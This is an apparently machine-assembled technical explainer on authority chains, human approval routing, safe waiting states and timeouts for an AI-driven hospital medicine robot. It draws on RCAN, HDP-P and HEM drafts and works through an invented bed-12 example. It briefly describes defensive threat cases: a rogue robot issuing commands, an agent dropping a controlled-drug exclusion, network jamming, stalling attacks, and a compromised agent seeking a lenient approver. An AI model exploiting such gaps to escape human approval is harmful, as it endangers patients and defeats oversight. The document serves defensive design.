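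This works for one person and one agent, but the hospital has two agents between the pharmacy lead and the robot. South lists such chains among the unsolved problems because agents that hand tasks to other agents have no clear mechanism for attenuation, the rule that each agent may pass on no more authority than it received. The scheduling agent also works for both pharmacists and nurses, and no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team.

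Several drafts from 2026 propose ways to fill the first gap. OAuth's existing "act" field can list every agent in a chain, but Parecki (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, points out that the field doesn't record the limits at each hop, and that the server issuing the token writes it without signed confirmation from the delegating agent. The draft adds a field with a record for each hop. The chain has to be a single line, so it wouldn't cover a robot that gets authority from the pharmacy lead through two agents at once.

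In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) wants any checkpoint to be able to confirm offline that a token carries no more authority than the one before it, which would suit a robot in a lift with no network. In *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, Kumar (2026) narrows authority through the existing token exchange and defines no new token fields, so the drafts differ on whether OAuth needs new ones.

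### RCAN's signed hops

The Robot Communication and Autonomy Network, or RCAN, is an open protocol for commanding robots. RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody*, written for version 1.5, uses a hospital as its warning. Without a chain, a rogue robot could command medicine-delivery robots although no human had authorised anything. A robot that commands another robot for a person must therefore attach a list of hops. Each hop gives its issuer, the human on whose behalf the chain operates, the time, the scope of the authority and the issuer's signature. The receiving robot then applies these rules:

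1. The chain has at most four hops.
2. Every signature is valid.
3. The named human holds the required permission on this robot.
4. No hop has a wider scope than the one before it.
5. Every hop is recent, which by default means no more than 3,600 seconds old.
6. The log includes the whole chain.

If a robot sends a command with no chain, the receiver rejects it. A person who commands a robot directly doesn't need one.

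The hospital's senders are programs, though, and later versions of the protocol have looser rules for some programs. Merry (2026), in *Closing 17 RCAN v2.2 compliance gaps in one sprint*, describes the rules for software that connects through the Model Context Protocol. A robot commanding another robot needs at least one hop in the delegation chain, but a client that a human has configured needs no chain, because its token counts as authorised in advance. If the hospital connected the fleet planner this way, the robot might never receive the pharmacy lead's name. RCAN's *Role-Based Access Control*, from version 2.1, also defines machine roles that can command other robots with no human in the loop. For medicines, the hospital should require a full chain from every sender.

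The scopes are also too coarse for a medicine drawer. RCAN ranks them from "discover" up to "safety". An agent with the "chat" scope may speak, navigate and describe a scene, while "control" allows every action. Unlocking one drawer for one patient and unlocking every drawer on the ward both fall under "control", so going from the first to the second wouldn't break the rule against widening.

### What HDP-P's token adds

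The token in HDP-P, Helixar Labs' specification, is much more specific about what the robot may physically do. The published example is for a factory arm, and the last column shows what a hospital might write instead.

| Field | Factory arm | Ward robot (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | One arm, by serial number | One robot, by serial number |
| Workspace | Assembly cell 3 | Ward 4 |
| Permitted actions | Pick, place, open and close the grip | Travel, scan a wristband, unlock drawer 3 |
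| Excluded zones | Staff area, electrical cabinet | Isolation rooms |
| Force limit | 50 newtons | 20 newtons |
| Speed limit | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Onward delegation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The token is tied to one machine, so it doesn't work if copied to another robot. Helixar Labs recommends anchoring the hardware identity in a secure chip, since an ordinary network address is weaker evidence. The token also contains a digital fingerprint of the robot's control model, so replacing the model invalidates the permission. Where onward delegation is allowed, the token can list the agents that may receive authority and cap the number of further hops. The pharmacy lead's grant would have to allow two hops, first to the fleet planner and then to the robot.

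HDP-P is less helpful about whom to ask, because it sends confirmation requests to whoever signed the token. On the ward, that is the pharmacy lead.

### The medicine order, hop by hop

Suppose the hospital combines RCAN's signed hops with limits as specific as HDP-P's, and the morning's chain looks like this:

| Signed | From | To | Scope | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 07:30 | Pharmacy lead | Scheduling agent | Medicine rounds on wards 3 to 6, no controlled drugs | 1.0 m/s |
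| 07:41 | Scheduling agent | Fleet planner | Round on ward 4, no controlled drugs | 0.8 m/s |
| 08:05 | Fleet planner | Ward robot | Unlock drawer 3 at bed 12 for the patient named in the order, no controlled drugs | 0.5 m/s |

For hop i, let Pᵢ be the set of permitted actions, Eᵢ the set of exclusions, vᵢ the speed limit and tᵢ the time of signing. With a lifetime of T for each hop, the chain is sound if the signatures are valid and

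P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁, E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ E₃, v₃ ≤ v₂ ≤ v₁, and now ≤ min(t₁, t₂, t₃) + T

Along the chain, permissions can only shrink, exclusions can only grow, and speed limits can only fall. The chain expires when its oldest signature reaches age T. With T set to one hour, this chain is valid until 08:30. The robot reaches the bed at 08:12, when the oldest signature is 42 minutes old, and every check passes.

The drawer still stays shut because the robot has authority to unlock it for the patient named in the order, and the wristband indicates someone else. The robot can't use the delegation chain to establish who is in the bed, since the chain is proof of who authorised the round.

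Now suppose a broken lift delays the robot until 08:31. The pharmacy lead's hop is 61 minutes old, so the chain fails even though the fleet planner signed its own hop only 26 minutes ago. The nurse can't repair this, because the authority never came from the nurse. The pharmacy lead has to sign again, or someone whom the lead has authorised to renew the grant. (The error codes in RCAN's delegation rules include none for an expired hop, so a builder would have to add one.)

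The lead would have to sign at least three times for a three-hour round. Software could renew the grant with the lead's key, but then the signature would no longer show that a person was involved. It would be better to let the human's hop last a whole shift and keep the agents' hops short, but that would require changing RCAN's rule, which applies the same lifetime to every hop.

A widened scope can be hard to spot. Suppose the fleet planner copies the permitted actions correctly but leaves out the ban on controlled drugs. The command would pass a check that compares only the lists of permitted actions, yet the robot would appear to have authority that the pharmacy lead withheld. The robot should reject the command and report it, because the omission may be due to a fault or an attack. It shouldn't ask the nurse to approve the command, since the nurse can't grant that authority either.

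If the hospital has made the first hop last a month, it causes trouble when the sponsor leaves before it expires. For example, if the pharmacy lead resigns on Friday, the signature still verifies on Monday. RCAN's third rule catches this only if the hospital has removed the lead's permissions on the robot. Helixar Labs calls for checking, immediately before every irreversible action, whether the issuer has revoked the token, but this also works only if somebody has revoked it.

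*Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) specifies that revoking one hop voids every later hop. That is the right rule, but it would stop the rounds on all four wards at once. The hospital should therefore have the successor sign a new first hop before the lead's last day. Changing the name in the sponsor field isn't enough, because the old signature remains in the chain. Beyer doesn't define how news of a revocation reaches the robot, and an offline check can't detect one made after the robot lost its connection.

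### Choosing whom to contact

Every hop in an RCAN chain carries the name of the human who authorised it. A robot that simply follows the chain upwards will therefore call the pharmacy lead about everything. To reach the right person, it needs a separate directory of which roles may decide which questions, who is on duty in each role and how to contact them. The gate can then use this procedure:

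1. Check the delegation chain. Reject the command if a signature is invalid or a scope has widened. If a hop has merely expired, ask for a renewal.
2. Work out what needs deciding, and split it if different people know different parts.
3. For each question, find the humans whose authority covers it.
4. Drop anyone who can't answer within the time budget, and anyone the rules exclude, such as a person approving their own request.
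5. Put the rest in order. This list is the designation chain, the people to contact in turn if earlier ones don't answer.
6. Ask the first person, and move to the next at once if the message can't be delivered.
7. When an answer arrives, confirm that it came from someone on the list and concerns this action. Then check the rules and the scene again before moving.

At bed 12, the time budget might be two minutes. The identity question goes to the nurse at the bedside, with the nurse in charge of the ward as a substitute. For the question about the order, the directory lists two pharmacists on duty and the prescribing doctor, but the procedure drops the doctor, who is operating. The pharmacy lead isn't on the list for either question.

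The rule about failed delivery matters a lot when the robot has only two minutes. If the first pharmacist's phone is off and the robot waits a minute for a reply, half the time is gone. If the messaging system instead reports the failure after five seconds, 115 seconds remain for the second pharmacist.

The robot may also need evidence that the person answering is at the bed. RCAN has a suitable mechanism, though it recommends it for a different purpose, clearing an emergency stop. The robot either displays a one-time code for the person to scan or measures the person's distance by radio, then issues a single-use token that lasts 300 seconds. The ward robot could ask for the same evidence before accepting an answer to "Who is in this bed?"

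### Three routes to an answer

The question can go straight to the human at the root of the chain, up through the agents, or to a duty pool, a group of staff to whom the sponsor has already delegated the decision.

| Route | Speed | Accuracy | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy lead directly | One message, but often no answer at night | Exact wording, but the lead can't see the patient | One clear name, possibly the wrong one |
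| Up through the agents | Slower at every step | Agents may reword the question or answer it themselves | Hard to reconstruct |
| Duty pool | Fast if the pool has staff | Someone can check the facts | Clear if the log names the individual |

None of the proposals includes an experiment comparing these routes, but rough arithmetic gives an idea of the delay and error that relaying adds. The question would pass through the fleet planner and the scheduling agent on its way to the lead, and the answer would come back through both, making four relays. At the 2.5 to 5 seconds per command that Berman and colleagues estimate for general language models, these would add 10 to 20 seconds. If each relay preserved the meaning 95% of the time, all four would preserve it only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

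The agents may still have useful information, such as the scheduling agent's record that two patients swapped beds at seven o'clock. The gate can request such facts and attach them to the question, labeled with their source, while the question and the answer pass directly between the robot and the person.

For most decisions on a ward, the duty pool is the best of the three. The pharmacy lead could sign a grant that lets any pharmacist on duty confirm or refuse a held dose on wards 3 to 6. This grant is another hop in the delegation chain, so it can't give the pharmacists more authority than the lead has. The hospital has to separately grant nurses the authority to identify patients, because the lead can't grant it. Each question should go to one named member of the pool at a time. Questions can also queue, which affects how many staff the pool needs. Questions about the grant itself, such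 as whether to renew it or add a ward, should still go to the lead.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes this kind of routing in far more detail than RCAN or HDP-P. HEM is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It places an enforcement component between the agent and its actions, much like the gate. When a trigger fires, the component blocks every change to the affected object until a human decides. The agent may keep reading and planning, but it can't act or opt out.

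HEM has ten triggers. The ward examples here are invented:

| Trigger | On the ward |
| --- | --- |
| A policy requires a human decision | The wristband doesn't match the order |
| The agent declares that it needs help | The planner can't tell which of two orders is current |
| A reading crosses a set threshold | The medicine drawer gets too warm |
| The mission is no longer valid | The hospital suspends the round |
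| The laws of two jurisdictions conflict | Unlikely |
| The agent sees evidence of extreme harm, or of a legal violation (two triggers) | Records suggest that someone is stealing drugs |
| A resource budget will run out, is running low or has run out (three triggers) | The planner has used up its paid model calls |

The triggers for harm, legal violations and resources must not depend on the agent expressing doubt, because some models report their own confidence poorly.

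HEM also requires human review of every action in certain fields. For medicine, it lists diagnosis, treatment planning, prescription, enrolment in clinical trials and drug recommendations. Handing over a dose that a doctor has already prescribed isn't on the list. If the hospital decided it belonged there, HEM would require the question to go to the "highest-authority" chain, not only to a local one. Calling the medical director about a wristband would be slower than asking the nurse and no more accurate.

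The enforcement component builds and signs a request that includes the ordered designation chain, the state of the object and any goal, proposed action and confidence the agent has declared. It sends the request to the first person in the chain. Messaging services that carry the request may not edit or summarise it. The request counts as delivered only once the channel acknowledges delivery, and if delivery fails, it goes to the next person immediately. HEM also gives each person a time limit and can suspend an approver who shows signs of fatigue. The agent never sees the list of people, which presumably makes it harder for a compromised agent to target a lenient approver.

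The person can choose among six decisions:

| Decision | Effect | At bed 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | The action goes ahead if policy permits it | Unlock the drawer |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with added conditions | Unlock it within the next minute |
| Redirect | A different action replaces the proposed one, if policy permits it | Return the medicine to the pharmacy |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authority | End the robot's session |
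| Defer | The person gets more time, once | Let the nurse find the patient's notes |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets more resources, for resource triggers only | Not applicable |

In HEM, "defer" means that a person postpones a decision, not that a robot holds an action. The list also lacks a plain "no". Two special kinds of request accept "deny", but Sato notes that the place of "deny" among the decision types is still unsettled. For other requests, a nurse who wants to refuse one dose has to redirect the robot or end its session. Redirecting is better because the robot can return the medicine and continue its round.

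Even after a person approves an action, HEM checks it against written policy, and the action doesn't happen if policy forbids it. Sato argues that the human and the policy have separate authority, with the human judging whether an action is appropriate in context and the policy determining whether it is permitted.

The builder has to include an exception in the wristband rule for a mismatch that an authorised nurse has resolved. If the rule forbids opening the drawer after any mismatch, the drawer will stay shut even if the nurse approves opening it. Approval with constraints can support this exception because it adds information to the policy check. In an emergency the rule itself may be wrong, and HEM doesn't let the person override it, so the ward needs another way to get the drug, such as a stock cupboard.

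In HEM, the person's signature covers the request number, their identity, the decision and the time, but not the drawer or the drug. Those details are in the request, which the enforcement component has signed separately. Anyone who wants to prove that the nurse approved this particular dose has to verify both signatures together. HEM rejects a second answer to a closed request, so nobody can reuse an old approval.

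The problem is harder if a supplier runs the fleet planner on its own servers. Sato leaves open whether one organisation's system must respect another's requirement for human review, and how it would verify an approval given elsewhere. The draft's worked examples involve chemotherapy scheduling, purchasing and hotel bookings, not robots. HEM can freeze a booking by refusing to change it, but a robot also needs a safe hold state.

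### What to log

Afterwards, an investigator should be able to reconstruct the authority for the action, the routing of the question and the decision. For bed 12 the log might read:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:12:04 | Wristband doesn't match the order; gate holds the action |
| 08:12:05 | Delegation chain valid, three hops, oldest signed at 07:30 |
| 08:12:06 | Identity question appears on the robot's screen; nurse opens it |
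| 08:12:41 | Nurse confirms that the patient is the one named in the order and has the wrong wristband |
| 08:12:42 | Order question goes to the first pharmacist |
| 08:12:47 | Delivery fails |
| 08:12:48 | Order question goes to the second pharmacist; phone acknowledges it |
| 08:13:52 | Second pharmacist confirms the order |
| 08:13:53 | Rules, chain and scene pass a second check |
| 08:13:54 | Gate records its permission, then unlocks the drawer |

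Helixar Labs requires the log entry to be written before the motors get the command, so a crash can't erase the evidence of what the robot was about to do. The entry includes the action's irreversibility class, fingerprints of the token and the control model, and any confirmations. A further entry should record whether the drawer opened. RCAN also records the model's confidence and the delegation path when it sends a command. An auditor can then look up which robots the fleet planner commanded that morning and who authorised it.

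Sato adds failed deliveries, expired time limits and rejected answers. HEM also logs each case in which its own trigger fired even though the agent had declared no uncertainty. A builder could use those entries to find overconfident agents. The draft recommends keeping the log for at least 14 months, while the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for deployers.

The account that submits an answer may not belong to the person responsible for it, for instance when a nurse uses a colleague's tablet. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) therefore separates the responsible participant from the authenticated actor. The hospital should log both and treat a difference as a reason to check the answer.

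The log also has to resist editing. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a software gate that can permit, defer or deny an action. Each record contains fingerprints of the action and the system's state, the policy version, the decision and a fingerprint of the previous record, so changing an old entry breaks the sequence. On one desktop-class computer, making and recording a decision took a median of 2.2 milliseconds, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.6 milliseconds. The benchmark involved no robot, but it suggests that careful logging would add almost no time compared with waiting for a human answer. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) also has the user's signed authorisation published in an append-only log before the agent acts.

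### How mature the proposals are

None of these proposals is an established standard for robots. An Internet-Draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and publication doesn't imply the IETF's endorsement.

| Proposal | Date or version | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-behalf-of extension (*OAuth 2.0 Extension*) | August 2025 | Draft expired in February 2026 |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | 2025 | Research framework built on existing login standards |
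| OAuth delegation chain (Parecki) | June 2026 | First draft |
| Offline attenuation (Asor) | August 2026 | First draft |
| OAuth profile for agents (Kumar) | August 2026 | Individual draft |
| Human-anchored identity (Beyer) | April 2026 | Architecture without a protocol, due to expire in October 2026 |
| Delegation receipts (Nelson) | May 2026 | Draft, already in its tenth version |
| Human interaction overlay (Okutomi) | August 2026 | "Intentionally incomplete" design note |
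| HDP-P (Helixar Labs) | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Draft with a demonstration |
| RCAN (RCAN) | Version 3.2.2 | Published specification with reference software |
| HEM (Sato) | September 2026 | Individual draft |

RCAN's delegation rules are less settled than the current version's "stable" label suggests. Section 12 held these rules in version 1.5 but now covers depth and sensing, and no section title in the current contents mentions delegation. According to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), version 3.0 stopped accepting messages signed only with Ed25519, the signature method used for delegation hops in version 1.5. One person, Craig Merry, designs and maintains the protocol.

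The hop limit has also changed, from four to three in the software that Merry describes. The hospital already uses all three, so adding another agent would make every command fail. The most powerful machine role depends on tokens from a foundation that didn't yet exist in March 2026, according to ContinuonAI's *RCAN v2.1* (2026).

HEM has changed quickly too. Sato published the first version on 10 May 2026 and the eighth on 5 September. One version in between had placeholders instead of the six decision types. The IETF listed Sato's June version as an individual submission that no IETF stream had taken up.

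There is very little evidence that anyone uses these chains on working robots. Merry shows the new delegation command running on a real robot, but the output shows no active delegation chain. In a Helixar Labs demonstration, HDP-P blocks a malicious command before it reaches an actuator. This shows that the check can work, but not how often it would stop legitimate work. Sato mentions a hotel-guest agent that delivers requests through WhatsApp and LINE, but doesn't report how people responded. Newer work still focuses on software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time, but its agents trade and transfer money.

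A hospital building this now would do best to use its existing login system, write its own specific scopes and keep the delegation chain format easy to replace. Before the robot carries any medicine, the hospital should test it with chains that have an expired hop, a missing exclusion or a signature from someone who has left. It should also switch off the first pharmacist's phone and check who gets the call.

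## Keeping the robot safe while it waits

While its question travels to the nurse and the pharmacist, the robot has to be somewhere. Even when it does nothing, it has weight, may be holding something hot, and takes up space that somebody else may need. Freezing on the spot is the obvious hold state, and it is often a bad one:

| Robot | If it freezes | A safer way to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm holding a crate overhead | The crate hangs above anyone who walks underneath | Put the crate on the nearest clear surface |
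| Kitchen robot frying food | The oil keeps heating | Move the pan to a cold surface and turn off the hob |
| Driverless car in a junction | It blocks other traffic, including ambulances | Clear the junction and stop at the kerb |
| Lifting robot with a patient halfway up | The patient hangs in a sling, perhaps in pain | Lower the patient back onto the bed |

Each of these robots has to finish a small movement before it can wait safely. The gate must allow that movement without asking for approval, because otherwise the robot would have to wait for an answer before it reached a safe position.

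### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explain how they work on a robot arm:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power goes off at once; each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path | Off |
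| 1 | The arm stops in a controlled way along its path, and then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The arm stops in a controlled way | On |

According to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, the US standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories and requires a reset to the initial state after a category 0 stop. A robot that waited in a category 0 stop couldn't simply resume the held action, and a humanoid would probably fall over.

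Waiting for an answer therefore usually calls for category 2. The European Union's Machinery Regulation permits a stop with the power on where operations need it, but requires continuous monitoring of the stopped condition. Category 2 isn't allowed for a shutdown in danger, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor. So a builder has to design the hold state and the emergency stop separately.

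The Machinery Regulation also forbids machines from dropping or throwing anything they are holding, even if the power or the network connection fails. A suction gripper would need a vacuum reserve or a mechanical catch to comply.

### The minimal risk condition

Driverless cars have a legal version of the hold state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, calls it the minimal risk condition and defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. To reach it, the car signals that it is going to stop, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure, and stops in the safest place that the traffic and road allow. It may leave this state only after its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone.

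*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds rules for automated parking, requires a car to enter the minimal risk condition without first asking a person if it recognises misuse or damage.

A minimal risk condition may be less safe than its name suggests. As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out, a car can reach this condition without analysing its surroundings and still be in danger. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a stop in a motorway lane as usually unsafe because other traffic is moving much faster. It recommends that a remote operator check whether the car can reach the hard shoulder, although a faulty car could swerve into the left lane and stop somewhere even riskier.

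Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, analysed publicly documented incidents in which driverless cars stopped. The cars obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and created access problems for passengers and pedestrians. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to interact with people rather than rely on stopping alone.

Official reports may miss some of these cases. The new global rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). But SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering standards body's comment on the draft rules, notes that manufacturers needn't report a car that reaches its "mitigated risk condition" (the newer term) in an unsafe place. A hospital can avoid this gap by logging where each robot waited and what it blocked.

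### Planning the wait in advance

For each action that might need approval, the builder can plan the wait before the robot ever performs it:

1. Find the last moment at which the robot can abandon the action without harm.
2. Make the robot ask before that moment, with enough time left to reach the hold state.
3. Define the hold state, including the robot's position, its grip, its power and what its sensors keep watching.
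4. Set the deadline for an answer.
5. Decide what the robot does if nobody answers.

The last moment to abandon an action is often earlier than it looks. The robot loses control of a tablet when the drawer unlocks, well before the patient swallows it. With a patient lift, the robot should ask before the sling takes any weight.

The builder of a moving vehicle can calculate the last point at which it can decide to stop. A car that travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop, so it has to decide at least 24 metres before a junction. If a person takes a minute to answer and the car keeps its speed, it has to ask 833 metres before that. In practice, it will usually have to stop before the junction and ask from there.

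The deadline depends on the hold state as well as on the question. Counting from the moment the robot asks, let H be how long the hold state stays safe and f the time the robot needs to carry out its fallback. Let U be how long an answer stays useful, and c the time needed to recheck the scene and act. Then

deadline = min(H − f, U − c)

Choosing a better hold state can gain more time than hurrying the person being asked. Suppose a kitchen robot with a pan on the heat asks whether a diner is allergic to nuts. The oil will smoke after 90 seconds and moving the pan takes 15, which leaves 75 seconds for an answer. The diner will wait five minutes for the food and rechecking takes 5 seconds, which leaves 295. The robot therefore needs an answer within 75 seconds. If it takes the pan off the heat before it asks, only the 295-second limit applies.

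### If nobody answers

The robot has four main options when the deadline passes:

| Default | When it suits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop safely | The robot can stay where it is | It blocks something or waits forever |
| Do a smaller, reversible action | The current position won't stay safe | The smaller action also goes wrong |
| Abandon the task | Somebody else can do it later | Nobody notices that it wasn't done |
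| Proceed | Waiting is clearly worse, and a human authorised this in advance | Silence counts as approval |

HDP-P's safe stop doesn't allow the robot to proceed, but Helixar Labs lets the builder define the stop, so it can include lowering a load first. Similarly, UN Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping requires a car to be able to come to a stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over, according to a summary hosted by MarkLines.

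If the robot proceeds by default when nobody answers, the human goes from being in the loop, where they must approve the action, to being on the loop, where they can only step in to stop it. An attacker who could jam the ward's network for two minutes could also get the drawer open. Helixar Labs warns of a related attack, in which somebody withholds confirmations to stall a robot. If the default is a safe stop, that attack would delay the robot but wouldn't release any medicine.

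The first three defaults work best in sequence. The robot holds until the deadline, takes whatever small action frees the space, then abandons the task and tells a named person that it remains undone. Without that message, a missed dose might go unnoticed until the next shift.

### HEM's time limits

HEM, Sato's draft for routing questions to people, sets these limits for the designation chain:

| Event | Rule |
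| --- | --- |
| A person receives the question | They get at least 60 seconds to answer |
| They ask for more time | They can do so once, for no longer than their original limit |
| Their extended time is running out | They should get a reminder when 20% remains |
| They don't answer | The next person must be notified within 30 seconds |
| Nobody in the chain answers | The case is suspended by default, or the session ends |

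The builder must choose in advance what happens at each timeout. When one person's time runs out, the question normally passes to the next, but HEM also allows suspension, ending the session or automatic approval. Automatic approval is allowed only if written policy permits the action. It is not allowed for actions classed as high-value, for cases where a policy called for a human decision, or after everyone in the chain has failed to answer. At bed 12, a policy requires a human decision, so the drawer could never open just because nobody answered.

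These limits are too long for the two-minute budget at bed 12, which runs from 08:12:04 to 08:14:04. The order question went to the first pharmacist at 08:12:42. The phone was off, so the question moved on within seconds. If the phone had rung unanswered, HEM would have waited until 08:13:42, and the second pharmacist might not have heard about the question until 08:14:12, eight seconds after the deadline. In the log, the second pharmacist took 64 seconds to answer, which would have been too late under a 60-second limit. The hospital would have to list a single pharmacist with a longer limit, depart from HEM's minimum, or find a hold state that gives it more time.

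HEM's outcomes also describe records more than machines. The draft's name for the suspended state is "BOOKING_SUSPENDED", and a person has to resolve the suspension. That works for a hotel room, but it doesn't specify where a robot should put a crate. HEM also freezes the affected object, so if the builder defines that object as the whole robot, the robot can't lower its load or move out of a doorway. It is better to define the object as only the drawer or the dose. If HEM ends the session and revokes the agent's authority, the robot must still be able to reach its hold state without that authority.

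### When waiting does the harm

Sometimes any delay is dangerous. A patient may start to slip out of a sling, or staff may need to get past the robot to reach someone whose heart has stopped. There is no time for a question, but a human can have answered it beforehand. An emergency authorisation of this kind would need to contain:

- the name of the person who signs it and the source of their authority
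- any consent from the affected person, or the legal basis for acting without it
- the robot and the place it covers
- the trigger, described in terms the robot can measure, preferably with two independent signals
- the permitted action, with limits on force, speed or dose
- how long the robot must first try to reach someone, if at all
- who can cancel the action on the spot, including the affected person
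- an expiry date
- what the robot does afterwards and whom it informs

For the patient lift, the instruction might read: "If the strap sensors and the camera both show the patient slipping, lower the sling to the bed at no more than 0.1 m/s and call the nurse." This is narrow enough for a person to judge in advance, whereas "Act in the patient's best interests" leaves the decision to the robot.

HDP-P's timeout rule has no emergency exception, so it would leave little room for such an authorisation in its two highest irreversibility classes. Lowering a patient onto a bed would probably fall below those classes, but injecting adrenaline wouldn't. That line seems reasonable on a ward, where staff can give the injection themselves.

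### Approvals that arrive late

If the pharmacist's approval arrives after the case has closed, HEM rejects it even if the signature is valid, and logs the attempt. The robot would have to ask again.

An approval that arrives in time can still be out of date. At bed 12, the approval depended on the right patient being in the bed, the nurse being there to give the tablet, and the order still being current. HEM's policy check after an approval covers part of this problem. If somebody cancels the agent's mission during the wait, HEM also ends the session and tells the people it contacted. But the nurse may have left without any record changing, so the robot has to look at the scene again before it moves.

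HEM lets a person approve an action for a limited time, but the limit applies to when the action starts, so a slow action can finish after the approval expires. This hardly matters for the drawer, because its lock opens in a second. But a robot arm that takes 40 seconds to carry a knife across a table could start one second before the approval expires and arrive 39 seconds after. The robot should check the approval again just before the handover.

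The situation can also change while the person is deciding. Suppose the medicine drawer overheats after the nurse has opened the question. HEM adds the warning to the existing request and sends it again under the same request number. If the nurse had already pressed "approve" on the old version, the answer would carry the right number even though the nurse hadn't seen the warning. The gate should compare the time of the answer with the time of the update, and ask again if the answer came first.

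### Stopping and restarting

Anybody who sees danger must be able to stop the robot without approval. A needless stop usually delays work by a few minutes, but waiting for permission to stop could result in someone losing a hand. Helixar Labs requires the emergency stop to work independently of the authorisation software, and RCAN's robot protocol never blocks a stop command. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.

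Under the same regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A patient lift could therefore lower its sling when someone presses the button. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so a robot with a stop button still needs a hold plan.

Restarting is different, because someone may have reached into the machine after it stopped. The Machinery Regulation says that releasing the emergency stop must only permit a restart and must not cause one. RCAN lets the robot's operator go further and require a presence token, the proof of being nearby that could also accompany the nurse's answer about identity. The robot issues it after one of three checks:

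| Check | Evidence of presence |
| --- | --- |
| The person scans a one-time code on the robot's screen | They can see the screen |
| The robot measures Bluetooth signal strength | They are typically within 5 metres |
| The robot measures distance with ultra-wideband radio | Their distance, to within about 30 cm |

Without the token, the robot rejects the command to clear the stop. The checks aren't equally convincing. Someone in the next room could pass the Bluetooth check, and a colleague could send a photo of the code to someone elsewhere. The person could also walk away during the five minutes the token is valid. None of the checks proves that the person looked under the robot, so the restart screen should ask them to confirm the area is clear.

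Remote staff have a narrower role. Where the Machinery Regulation requires a remote supervisor for an autonomous mobile machine, that person's controls may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may use them only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera. If this rule covers the ward robot, the control-room operator could move it out of a doorway remotely but not open its drawer. Read literally, the rule requires a view even for the remote stop, which is another reason to keep a stop button on the robot itself.

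### The hold plan for bed 12

The hospital's plan for a wristband mismatch could look like this:

| Item | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Last moment to abandon | Just before the drawer unlocks |
| When to ask | As soon as the scan shows a mismatch |
| Position | Beside the bed, clear of the door and the route for a resuscitation trolley |
| Drawer | Locked, with a latch that stays shut if the power fails |
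| Wheels | Stopped with the power on; staff can release them and push the robot away |
| Screen | "Waiting for an identity check", with no patient details that visitors could read |
| Sensors | Watching for people nearby and for any change of patient |
| Deadline | Two minutes |
| No answer, or no network | Keep the drawer locked, show "dose not given", alert the nurse in charge, then leave the bedside |
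| Urgent medicine | Alert the nurse in charge at once so that staff can use the stock cupboard |
| Late approval | Reject it, scan again and ask a new question |
| Resuscitation nearby | Move aside under an emergency authorisation, with the drawer locked |
| After an emergency stop | Restart only when a nurse at the bed has scanned the code and confirmed that the area is clear |

If the network is down, the alert to the nurse in charge won't get through, so the robot also needs a light or a sound that staff on the ward will recognise.

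After leaving the bedside, the robot can continue its round with the undelivered dose locked away. But if the patient in bed 12 is wearing someone else's wristband, that other person may be wearing the wrong one too. The gate should also hold that person's medicines until a nurse has checked both patients. HEM handles each object's case independently, so the builder would have to add this link between the two patients.

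## Answering in time

The hold plan for bed 12 gives people two minutes to answer. In the invented log, the drawer unlocked after 110 seconds, so the hospital met its deadline by ten seconds. A delay like this has seven parts: detecting the need to ask, sending the request, reaching a free person, understanding the scene, deciding, replying, and rechecking before the robot moves. At bed 12 they added up like this:

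| Part of the delay | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting the mismatch, checking the chain, sending the first question | 2 |
| Nurse understands, decides and replies | 35 |
| Sending the second question | 1 |
| Failing to reach the first pharmacist | 6 |
| Second pharmacist understands, decides and replies | 64 |
| Rechecking and unlocking | 2 |

The nurse and the pharmacist took 99 of the 110 seconds. A faster network would have saved about a second. Sending both questions at the start would have saved 36 seconds, because the pharmacist could have checked the order while the nurse checked the patient. But the pharmacist would waste a minute whenever the nurse found the wrong patient in the bed.

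Detection can also be slow. Zhu and colleagues' safety check takes 20 seconds, so a robot that ran it before asking and again after the answer would use a third of its two minutes on the checks.

### Network delay

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of machines asking distant people for help, and much of the public argument about them concerns the network. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) published what they disclosed:

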